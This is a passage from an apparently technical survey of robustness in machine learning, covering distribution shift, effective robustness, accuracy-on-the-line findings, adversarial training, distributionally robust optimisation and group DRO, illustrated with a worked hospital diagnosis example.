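S is best by shifted accuracy, and R is best by the other two measures. S loses slightly less accuracy than T, but T does better than its baseline and S does worse than its own. A hospital choosing one of the three for the shifted population should still take S, because it makes the fewest errors there. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps with the shift itself or only makes the classifier better in general.

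Taori and colleagues also show that effective robustness can be misused, since a method can raise it while ruining a classifier's ordinary accuracy. They therefore add relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from applying a method to a given classifier, and require a useful method to improve both effective and relative robustness.

### What 204 image classifiers showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet photographs under 213 test conditions. For the baseline, they plotted acc₂ against acc₁ for 78 standard models on log-odds axes and fitted a straight line. On ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the line explained nearly all the variation between the standard models, all of which lost accuracy. People do about equally well on the two test sets, so harder images do not explain the drop, whereas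 they do when the two hospitals' mix changes.

Against this baseline, most methods meant to make classifiers robust helped little on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case, it cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 percentage points.

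The team then asked whether success on synthetic tests carried over to natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, average accuracy on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation for resistance to adversarial attacks was −0.05. Both correlations use averages over many synthetic tests, and accuracy under some single corruptions, such as blur or changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better.

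On video, adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. In these tests acc₂ was the accuracy on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames, which resembles an adversarial test because both use the worst case in a neighbourhood. But the networks' relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, so an ordinary network of the same design would still have made fewer errors on the same frames. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. The 2020 evidence is therefore a reason not to assume that adversarial robustness carries over to distribution shift, but it doesn't show that it never does, and later studies have also found both outcomes.

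A baseline also depends on how the shifted test set was built. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate networks each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line does not fit this pattern, so the team fitted two line segments.

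### Accuracy on the line

Theory alone only loosely limits how much a shift can change accuracy. The change cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. For the hospitals' change of mix that distance is 0.4, so the bound allows accuracy to fall from 0.909 to 0.509, but the actual fall was only 0.054.

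Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a far tighter pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy) instead of accuracy. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line. The line explained 99.5% of the variation for 1,060 models of small photographs tested on a newly collected set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training longer, using more data from the same source or changing a network's size moved models along the line but not off it.

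A version of the hospital example shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the score combines many laboratory measurements, and rival programs weight them differently. If every measurement is twice as noisy at A as at B, then each program's Φ⁻¹(accuracy) at A is half its value at B. A program with 97.7% accuracy at B gets 84.1% at A, one with 93.3% gets 77.3%, and one with 84.1% gets 69.1%. If only some of the measurements were noisier at A, programs that relied on those would fall below the line. Miller and colleagues analyse a similar Gaussian model and use it to correctly identify the structure of the noise as one reason why adding Gaussian noise to small photographs makes accuracies depart from the line.

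Their own data included an exception to the line, a task of finding tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, so the line would have been almost no help to a buyer choosing between them.

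### When better models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which the relationship was reversed, so models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy after the shift. They point out that many studies choose which model to report by its ordinary accuracy, which on such data discards the models that withstand the shift best.

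One cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the training population but fails or reverses elsewhere. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a program can gain accuracy by recognising the machine. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can also be enough when there are nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class. They prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after a shift under these conditions.

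An average over a whole hospital may hide such a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to recognise those with no abnormal finding, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images (77% of the total) on which it was −0.60.

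Because a search of this kind could find almost any pattern, they used one group of models to guide it and another to test the result. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the subset of images misclassified most often had a weak one, so difficulty alone did not explain the reversal. The largest clearly reversed subset ranged from 6% of the images in a collection of sketches to 77% of the X-rays.

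According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital are the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The correlation behind this alarming description doesn't give the size of the loss. Suppose one program scores 71% on the reversed 77% of images and 60% on the rest, while a second scores 70% and 90%. The second is one percentage point worse on most patients but much better overall, at 75% against 68%. A hospital would need the accuracies themselves, for groups of patients that it can identify in advance. The search doesn't supply such groups directly, because it requires knowing which predictions were right. However, the team did find that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

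Researchers also disagree about what the line means. Many took it to mean that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the popular test sets never change the spurious correlations they are supposed to test, and that the line disappears on sets that do. This is a good reason not to assume that the line always holds. The popular test sets are still useful, though, because a hospital wants to know how well a program performs on the shift it will actually face, whether or not that shift breaks a spurious correlation.

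### Large pretrained models

Since 2020, developers have increasingly started from a large model pretrained on a huge general dataset and adapted it to their task. Such models do much better on the classic shifted test sets, but a dataset taken from the whole web may already contain the "shifted" population.

CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions, seemed unusually good at recognising drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M, a web collection used to train such models, were renditions, such as drawings and paintings, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. When the researchers retrained CLIP on 57 million images filtered to leave only natural ones, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness had come from training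 on images in the same style as the test images.

The same problem affects corrupted photographs, because the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions too odd to be common online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The accuracies of 58 models varied widely on these distortions, whereas the good models scored about the same on the older corruptions. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on the new distortions.

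A second explanation for the success of large models is that they are more accurate in general, an effect that effective robustness is meant to remove. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, found that larger models lost less accuracy. Once the analysis controlled for ordinary accuracy, the number of parameters explained none of the improvement. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar result for models pretrained on tables. All the models did worse after the shifts, and the apparent advantage of those pretrained on real rather than synthetic tables came from better ordinary performance.

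*nnFoundation* (September 2026) lets one roughly separate the two effects in medical imaging. It tested radiology models on data from other sites and scanners, using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the region a model outlines and the correct one. A model trained from scratch kept 87.4% of its score after the shift and reached 70.4 points. Pretraining raised the share kept by 1.4% and the shifted score by 4.5 points. If the 1.4% means percentage points, and one estimates the original scores by dividing the average shifted scores by the shares kept, about three of the 4.5 points come from better ordinary performance and the rest from keeping more of it, though patients at the new site benefit equally from both.

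Results also depend on the shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that pretraining raised one network's average score from 60 to 83 on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53 to 68 on real-world ones. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), CLIP scored only 38% on one set of naturally misleading images, while a newer model, SigLIP2, was more robust in nearly every test.

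Pretraining can even reverse a ranking. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compared DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with a linear classifier at detecting fake news. DistilBERT was nearly perfect on articles held out at random. On new topics, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on real and fake articles, was 61%, against 95% for the linear model. On articles from a later period, DistilBERT was slightly ahead again. Balanced accuracy matters here because the share of fake articles also changed. As with the label shift at hospital A, that change alone can sharply lower a measure such as the share of alarms that are correct, even if the classifier tells the classes apart as well as before.

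### Should accuracy measure robustness at all?

All three measures in the table are based on accuracy. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, object that this mixes robustness with performance. For example, a program that calls every patient healthy would rise from 50% to 90% accuracy under the label shift at hospital A, although its predictions never change.

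They propose posterior agreement, which compares the class probabilities for each case before and after the shift. For every class, one multiplies the two probabilities, and then adds up the products. Apart from a constant, the score averages the logarithm of this sum over N cases:

(1/N) Σᵢ log Σ_c p_λ(c|xᵢ) p_λ(c|xᵢ′)

Here xᵢ is the original case and xᵢ′ is its shifted version. The number λ makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter, and one chooses the λ that gives the highest score. Sharper probabilities increase the agreement for cases that keep their predicted class but greatly reduce it for cases that flip, so a classifier with many flips needs flatter probabilities and gets a lower score.

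With the faulty instrument at A and no adjustment to the program's probabilities, a patient whose reading moves from 1.0 to 1.5 has probabilities of illness of 0.88 and 0.95, which gives an agreement of 0.84. For a second patient, whose reading moves from −0.25 to 0.25, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62 and the agreement is 0.47. The calculation doesn't use a patient's true class, so the second patient's agreement is 0.47 whether the shift caused an error (if she is healthy) or corrected one (if she is ill).

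That is the proposal's main weakness as a replacement for accuracy. Posterior agreement counts every flip at A (12.1%) against the program, including those that correct a diagnosis (4.6%). It also misses the change of mix. Each patient is unchanged when compared with herself, so agreement is at its maximum even though the hospital makes 54 more errors per thousand patients. The score in effect averages the stability of individual predictions, so the always-healthy program gets the top mark. Freiesleben and Grote's condition that a model must first perform well would exclude that program, but checking the condition requires measuring accuracy.

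Carvalho and colleagues tested the score on adversarial attacks and on shifts between image collections, and report that it separates models more finely than accuracy-based measures. Finer separation is useful only if the differences matter to the user, and they may not matter to a hospital manager who cares about wrong diagnoses. The stronger argument for the score is that it can be computed without knowing the true classes. Hospital A could run blood samples through its old and new instruments on the same afternoon and see that many diagnoses disagree, weeks before follow-up showed who had been ill. Carvalho and colleagues regard the score and accuracy-based measures as complementary.

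## What does robust optimisation guarantee, and about what?

The measures described so far apply to a classifier that has already been trained. Robust optimisation accounts for possible changes while choosing the classifier or other decision. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) regard this as its main difference from other notions of robustness, which analyse a given algorithm and do not produce a new one.

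### An uncertain constraint and its robust counterpart

Textbook optimisation problems come with exact data. Borchers (2009), reviewing *Robust Optimization* by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski, points out that real data are often uncertain, so the plan calculated to be best can turn out to be impossible or far from the best.

Suppose a hospital laboratory can use its analyser for 480 minutes a day. A blood panel takes 4 minutes and a culture takes 10, so x₁ panels and x₂ cultures must satisfy 4x₁ + 10x₂ ≤ 480. A plan of 70 panels and 20 cultures uses exactly 480 minutes. But the analyser's speed varies from day to day, so a panel can take 3 to 5 minutes and a culture 8 to 12. The possible pairs of times form the uncertainty set. The robust counterpart requires the plan to fit into 480 minutes for every pair in the set.

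That is an infinite number of constraints, but they all hold exactly when the worst one does, as *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) explains. If coefficient i lies within dᵢ of a central value āᵢ, the worst case moves each coefficient to whichever end of its interval makes its own term largest. The counterpart is therefore a single constraint:

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ| ≤ b

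For the laboratory, this constraint is 5x₁ + 12x₂ ≤ 480. The original plan could need 590 minutes. If the laboratory must still do 20 cultures, it can promise only 48 panels a day, 22 fewer than in the original plan.

A smaller uncertainty set can allow more panels. Mondal and Ojha (2025), in *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems*, treat ellipsoidal sets as well as intervals. Using the ellipse that just fits inside the laboratory's rectangle of times replaces the sum of the dᵢ|xᵢ| with the square root of the sum of their squares, which allows 53 panels. But the ellipse excludes days when both tests are at their slowest, and on such a day the 53-panel plan would need 505 minutes.

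An uncertainty set specifies which values are possible but not how likely they are. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, call such data "uncertain-but-bounded". If we also assume a probability distribution, the set can give a probabilistic guarantee, which *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes as depending on the set's structure and size. For example, if the two times vary independently and uniformly over their intervals, the original plan overruns on half of all days, the plan with 53 panels on 3.7%, and the plan with 48 panels on none.

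### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, the features are the uncertain numbers and the weights are the decision. Let y be +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. The margin y(w·x + b) is then positive when the prediction is correct. If every feature may change by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ limit, every interval has half-width ε and the same algebra gives the worst-case margin:

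y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The result is positive exactly when the prediction is correct and its robustness radius exceeds ε.

The laboratory's program adds 100 measurements, each multiplied by 0.1. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.05, an ill patient with a score of 1.0 has a worst-case margin of 0.5. A rival program that uses a single measurement with a weight of 1 might give her a score of 0.8, with a worst-case margin of 0.75. The rival then has the larger worst-case margin, even though its margin on the recorded data is smaller. Training has to make this trade-off for all patients at once.

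### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same idea to neural networks. They look for the network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over cases. Each training case has its own uncertainty set, the ball around its input, so every case can suffer its own worst change at the same time.

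The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball and computes how the loss changes with each feature. It then moves every feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any feature that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they took seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

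The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the inner step finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth enough, because the gradient at the maximum then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on the altered inputs still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack. A conventionally trained network for handwritten digits classified 99.2% of unaltered images correctly but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. An adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. On the photographs, an adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate without an attack, and 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% accurate under attacks of one, seven and twenty steps.

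These last three figures show why adversarial training gives no certificate. Training reduces the loss that an attack finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly grouped, but they acknowledge that isolated, much larger maxima could exist. A network they trained against one-step attacks with a large ε resisted those attacks but had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

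A certificate requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, which methods such as interval bound propagation can supply. A linear classifier doesn't need such a bound, because its worst-case margin has an exact formula.

Even an exact solution to a robust optimisation problem gives only the best worst-case performance that the chosen type of model can achieve, which may be poor. Some of Mądry and colleagues' small networks could learn to classify unaltered images accurately, but predicted the same class for every image when trained against the strong attack. The objective is also an average over cases, so some predictions can be fragile even when its value is low.

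### Sets of populations

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses an uncertainty set 𝒬 of whole populations and looks for

min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)]

The subscript Q means the average is over population Q. Three kinds of set are common, and they can give very different worst cases for the same program.

A divergence ball contains the populations whose probabilities are close to the original ones. Take the chi-squared divergence, which Detavernier and De Bock also use for their neighbourhoods. If a program is wrong with probability p, the worst population within a chi-squared radius ρ gives all its errors the same extra weight and raises the error rate to

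p + √(ρp(1 − p))

The program for hospitals A and B has an overall error rate of 9.1%. A population consisting only of patients from A lies at a radius of 1 from the even mix and has an error rate of 15.9%. A ball of that radius also contains a population with an error rate of 38%, in which every patient the program misdiagnoses is about four times as common as in the even mix. No change in the hospitals' intake would single out those patients so precisely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that large sets of this kind can make training too pessimistic, because it prepares for implausible populations.

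A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability has to move to turn one population into the other. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) explain the practical difference. Divergence balls around the training data can only reweight cases that are already there, while Wasserstein balls can include new ones. If the patients' scores move by only 0.041 on average, the error rate can rise from 9.1% to 23.4%, because the worst population moves only correctly diagnosed patients within 0.5 of the cut-off. (Limiting every patient's change to 0.5 gives the same worst error rate, one minus the robust accuracy at that ε.)

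The third kind of set contains every mixture of some known groups, such as the patients of each hospital. A mixture's error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so it is highest when the whole population comes from the worst group. For the two hospitals, the highest error rate is 15.9%, the rate at A. The set reaches as far as the chi-squared ball of radius 1 but leaves out the implausible populations.

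### Choosing by the worst group

Group DRO trains a classifier to minimise the largest average loss in any known group. Its usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. For example, two classifiers might serve a population in which 80% of cases belong to one group and 20% to another.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 70% |
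| Second classifier | 88% | 84% | 87.2% | 84% |

The first classifier has the better average, but the second does better on its worst group. Their averages are equal when the smaller group makes up a third of the population. A hospital that is sure the share will stay between 10% and 30% could use that range as its uncertainty set. Robust optimisation would then pick the first classifier, whose worst average over that range is 87.5%, compared with 86.8% for the second. Using the full range of mixtures makes sense if nobody can predict the share, or if the hospital thinks that neither group should have to accept 70%.

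### Group DRO in practice

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading pattern holds for most of the training data. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network has to recognise blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are especially common in contradictions.

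Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group according to its current loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

Group DRO mostly failed with standard settings. The networks were large enough to fit practically every training case, so ordinary training had already reduced the loss to almost zero in every group, and group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. It became effective only with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by ending training after a few passes through the data (early stopping). The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

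| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The paper's text reports no improvement from group DRO under standard settings, although its figures show one of 17 points on Waterbirds. Regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the rare groups in the two image tasks, because when a network can't fit everything, ordinary training fails on the rare groups first. Combined with group DRO, a strong penalty on large weights had much the same effect as early stopping on the image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points lower than that of ordinary training.

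Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with sampling every group equally often. After tuning both methods, they found that equal sampling came within 3.4 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but scored only 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

### Simpler alternatives

Later studies narrowed the gap further. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded training cases until every group was as small as the smallest, then trained normally. Worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks averaged 78.8% with this method, 80.5% with group DRO and 73.5% with ordinary training. The method was also about seven times as fast as group DRO. Group DRO's higher average came entirely from MultiNLI; on the other three benchmarks, discarding data averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Their ordinary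 training also reached 79.7% on CelebA, well above Sagawa and colleagues' best figure of 47.8%, so part of group DRO's original advantage probably came from how the baseline was tuned.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that most of the network does not need robust training. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight. They therefore retrained only the last layer, on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy was then 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

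*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit of retraining mainly to better group balance in the retraining data. When those data were as unbalanced as the original training data, retraining brought no significant gain. Exact balance isn't essential, though. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates accuracy on balanced test data for many training mixes in a simplified Gaussian model. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%.

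These methods still need group labels, at least for choosing settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method got worse, group DRO by 14.9 points and discarding data by 10.4. Estimated groups may be good enough for training. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), a method using estimated groups averaged 72.6% on five tabular benchmarks, slightly above the 71.8% for group DRO with the true groups. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that choosing settings is unreliable when the validation data contain very few cases from the rare groups, which is common in medicine.

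Balancing the data does not directly minimise the worst group's loss, so it lacks group DRO's formal guarantee. This seems to matter little for large networks, because the guarantee concerns the training loss, which was almost no help in predicting test accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiments.

### Regularisation as robust optimisation

Regularisation made group DRO work, but for one well-known classifier it is itself a form of robust optimisation. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which penalises wrong predictions and correct ones with a margin below 1. The usual method adds a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu and colleagues prove that, if no linear classifier gets every training case right, these two problems have the same solutions:

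min over w, b of c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

min over w, b of max over δ₁, …, δₘ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

In the second problem, the sizes of the changes δᵢ to all m training inputs add up to at most c. The norm for these sizes is the dual of the norm used for w.

The proof bounds the increase in total loss from above and below. A change of size s lowers a margin by at most s‖w‖, so the whole budget can add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. It can always add exactly that much, because at least one training case is on the wrong side of the boundary and so already has positive loss. Applying the whole budget to that case raises its loss by c‖w‖.

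Suppose w = 1 and three patients have margins of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2.0. If the patients share a total perturbation budget of 0.6, the total loss can rise to at most 2.6, for example when the third patient's margin falls by 0.6. If each patient's score could change by 0.6, as in adversarial training, the total loss could reach 3.2.

When the condition about errors fails, the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage. For example, if the only two patients had margins of 2.0 and 1.5, a shared budget of 0.6 could raise the total loss only from 0 to 0.1, but the penalty would still be 0.6.

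Anyone who trains a regularised support vector machine on such data is therefore already solving a robust problem, though they may not know its uncertainty set. With 1,000 patients, a penalty of c = 0.5 protects against a total change of 0.5 across all of them, whereas allowing each patient a change of 0.5 would permit a total of 500. When the disturbance is random noise, ordinary regularisation often does better than giving every case its own uncertainty set. Xu and colleagues suggest that the shared limit explains this, since noise rarely harms every case at once.

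### What the bound covers

If developers solve the inner maximisation exactly or bound it from above, the result is an upper bound on the classifier's average loss for every member of the uncertainty set. The guarantee applies only to the objective they optimised and the set they chose.

Changes outside the set can lower accuracy below the guaranteed level. Treating the two hospitals as known groups guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.841 for any mix of their patients. But the instrument at A that reads 0.5 too high lowers accuracy there to 0.812, because it changes the scores within a group. To cover such changes, Jo and colleagues also put a Wasserstein ball around each group, with a larger radius when there are fewer training cases. Their guarantee still doesn't cover changes outside this larger set. They found that existing methods consistently failed when the rare groups changed between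 training and testing, while their own method remained robust.

On its own, the ceiling also applies only to distributions built from the training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a group DRO network on Waterbirds with a strong penalty, but its accuracy in the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. They then added a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups, which raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

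Extending the guarantee to new cases takes a statistical argument, and Xu and colleagues supply one for support vector machines. They treat new cases from the same population as disturbed copies of the training cases. With enough data, almost every new case can be paired with a training case of the same class at a distance of at most c. The error rate on new cases is then at most

c‖w‖ + (average hinge loss on the training data) + γ

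where γ covers the new cases without a partner and shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

It can shrink very slowly. The proof divides the range of possible inputs into small cells and needs enough cases to fill them evenly. For a single score between −5 and 5 and c = 0.5, there are 40 cells, counting the two classes separately. The inequality in the proof requires about 25,000 training patients to ensure, with 95% confidence, that more than 90% of an equally large group of new patients have partners. With ten such features, there are more than 10¹⁸ cells, so the inequality guarantees nothing for any realistic dataset.

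## When do these notions coincide, and when do they come apart?

Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) both prepare a classifier for a worst case, but they take averages and maxima in opposite orders. Adversarial training finds the worst allowed change to each input and then averages the losses. DRO averages the loss over each population in an uncertainty set and then takes the largest average. For one kind of uncertainty set, the two calculations give the same result.

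### Where the two orders agree

Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss of a fixed classifier on a case with features x and true class y, and P for the original population. The adversarial risk is

E_P[ sup over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x′, y) ]

and the distributional risk is

sup over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ(x, y)]

W∞ is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. It is at most ε when one can turn P into Q without moving any case further than ε. Cases may change their features but must keep their true class. If changing class added nothing to the distance, the worst population would be one with every patient relabelled, and accuracy would be zero.

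Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that the adversarial risk and the distributional risk are equal. Moving every case in P to its worst allowed input gives a population in the ball, because no case moves further than ε. The average loss on this population is the adversarial risk, so the distributional risk is at least as large. Conversely, the cases in any population Q in the ball can be paired with cases from P that have the same class and lie at most ε away. The loss on each case from Q can't exceed the worst loss within ε of its partner. Averaging over all pairs shows that the average loss on Q can't exceed the adversarial risk.

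The proof requires that a worst input exist for each case and that the moved cases form a proper probability distribution. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) ensures the first condition by requiring a loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the second can fail, because expanding a Borel set (the usual kind of set to which one can assign a probability) by ε sometimes produces a set that is not Borel. When the features are a list of real numbers, they prove the equality for every Lebesgue measurable loss. In more general spaces, they require the loss to be "upper semi-analytic", as all Borel functions are, and extend the probabilities to a larger family of sets. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions, as does the hospital program, whose errors for each class fill a half-line.

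The equality also implies the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example, in which a moved case keeps its original class. Under this definition, even the best possible classifier can have positive adversarial risk.

The adversarial risk on one population is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary risk on any other population in the ball around it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies this to training data that an attacker has altered. If the clean population lies within ε of the altered one, adversarial training on the altered data minimises an upper bound on the ordinary risk on clean data.

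### What changes when cases share a budget

Most work on Wasserstein balls limits how far cases move on average, rather than how far each case moves. The 1-Wasserstein distance limits the mean distance, and the 2-Wasserstein distance limits the root mean square. One reason to prefer these distances is that, as Staib and Jegelka point out, a large enough sample is close to its population in them, so the ball around the training data can include the true population. Every population in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε is also in the 1- and 2-Wasserstein balls of the same radius, so the worst case in those balls is at least as bad and can be much worse.

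A patient's margin is her score if she is ill and minus her score if she is healthy. Margins average 1 at both hospitals, with a standard deviation of 1 at A and 0.5 at B. If every score may move by at most ε = 0.5, a diagnosis can be wrong when the margin is 0.5 or less. The probability of this is Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 at A and Φ(−1) = 0.159 at B. The average is 0.234, so the worst-case accuracy is 0.766, which equals the robust accuracy found earlier.

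Now let the scores move by 0.5 on average. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a finite dataset the worst case is a fractional knapsack problem. Every new error is worth the same to the adversary but costs the patient's margin, so the adversary buys the cheapest errors first. Patients whom the program already misdiagnoses cost nothing. The adversary therefore moves everyone with a margin between 0 and some threshold t to the cut-off (or just past it), which at a hospital with standard deviation σ costs

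[Φ((t − 1)/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)] − σ[φ((t − 1)/σ) − φ(1/σ)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At t = 1.386 the cost is 0.363 at A and 0.636 at B, which averages 0.500 and uses up the budget. The error rates are then Φ(0.386) = 0.650 at A and Φ(0.772) = 0.780 at B, so the overall accuracy is 0.285.

| A limit of 0.5 on | Largest margin overcome | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's movement (p = ∞) | 0.50 | 0.766 |
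| The root-mean-square movement (p = 2) | 1.11 | 0.433 |
| The average movement (p = 1) | 1.39 | 0.285 |

A shared budget lets the adversary leave alone patients who are too far from the cut-off and use their allowance on others, which the individual limit doesn't permit. The ill patient at A with x = 1.0 has a radius twice the individual limit, so her diagnosis is the same in every population in the ∞-ball, but she is misdiagnosed in the worst population in the 1-Wasserstein ball. Hospital B has higher worst-case accuracy than A under the individual limit (0.841 against 0.691) but lower worst-case accuracy under the shared budget (0.220 against 0.350).

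The mean radius, with wrong predictions counted as zero, is the average movement at which every diagnosis can be wrong. For the two hospitals together, it is about 1.04.

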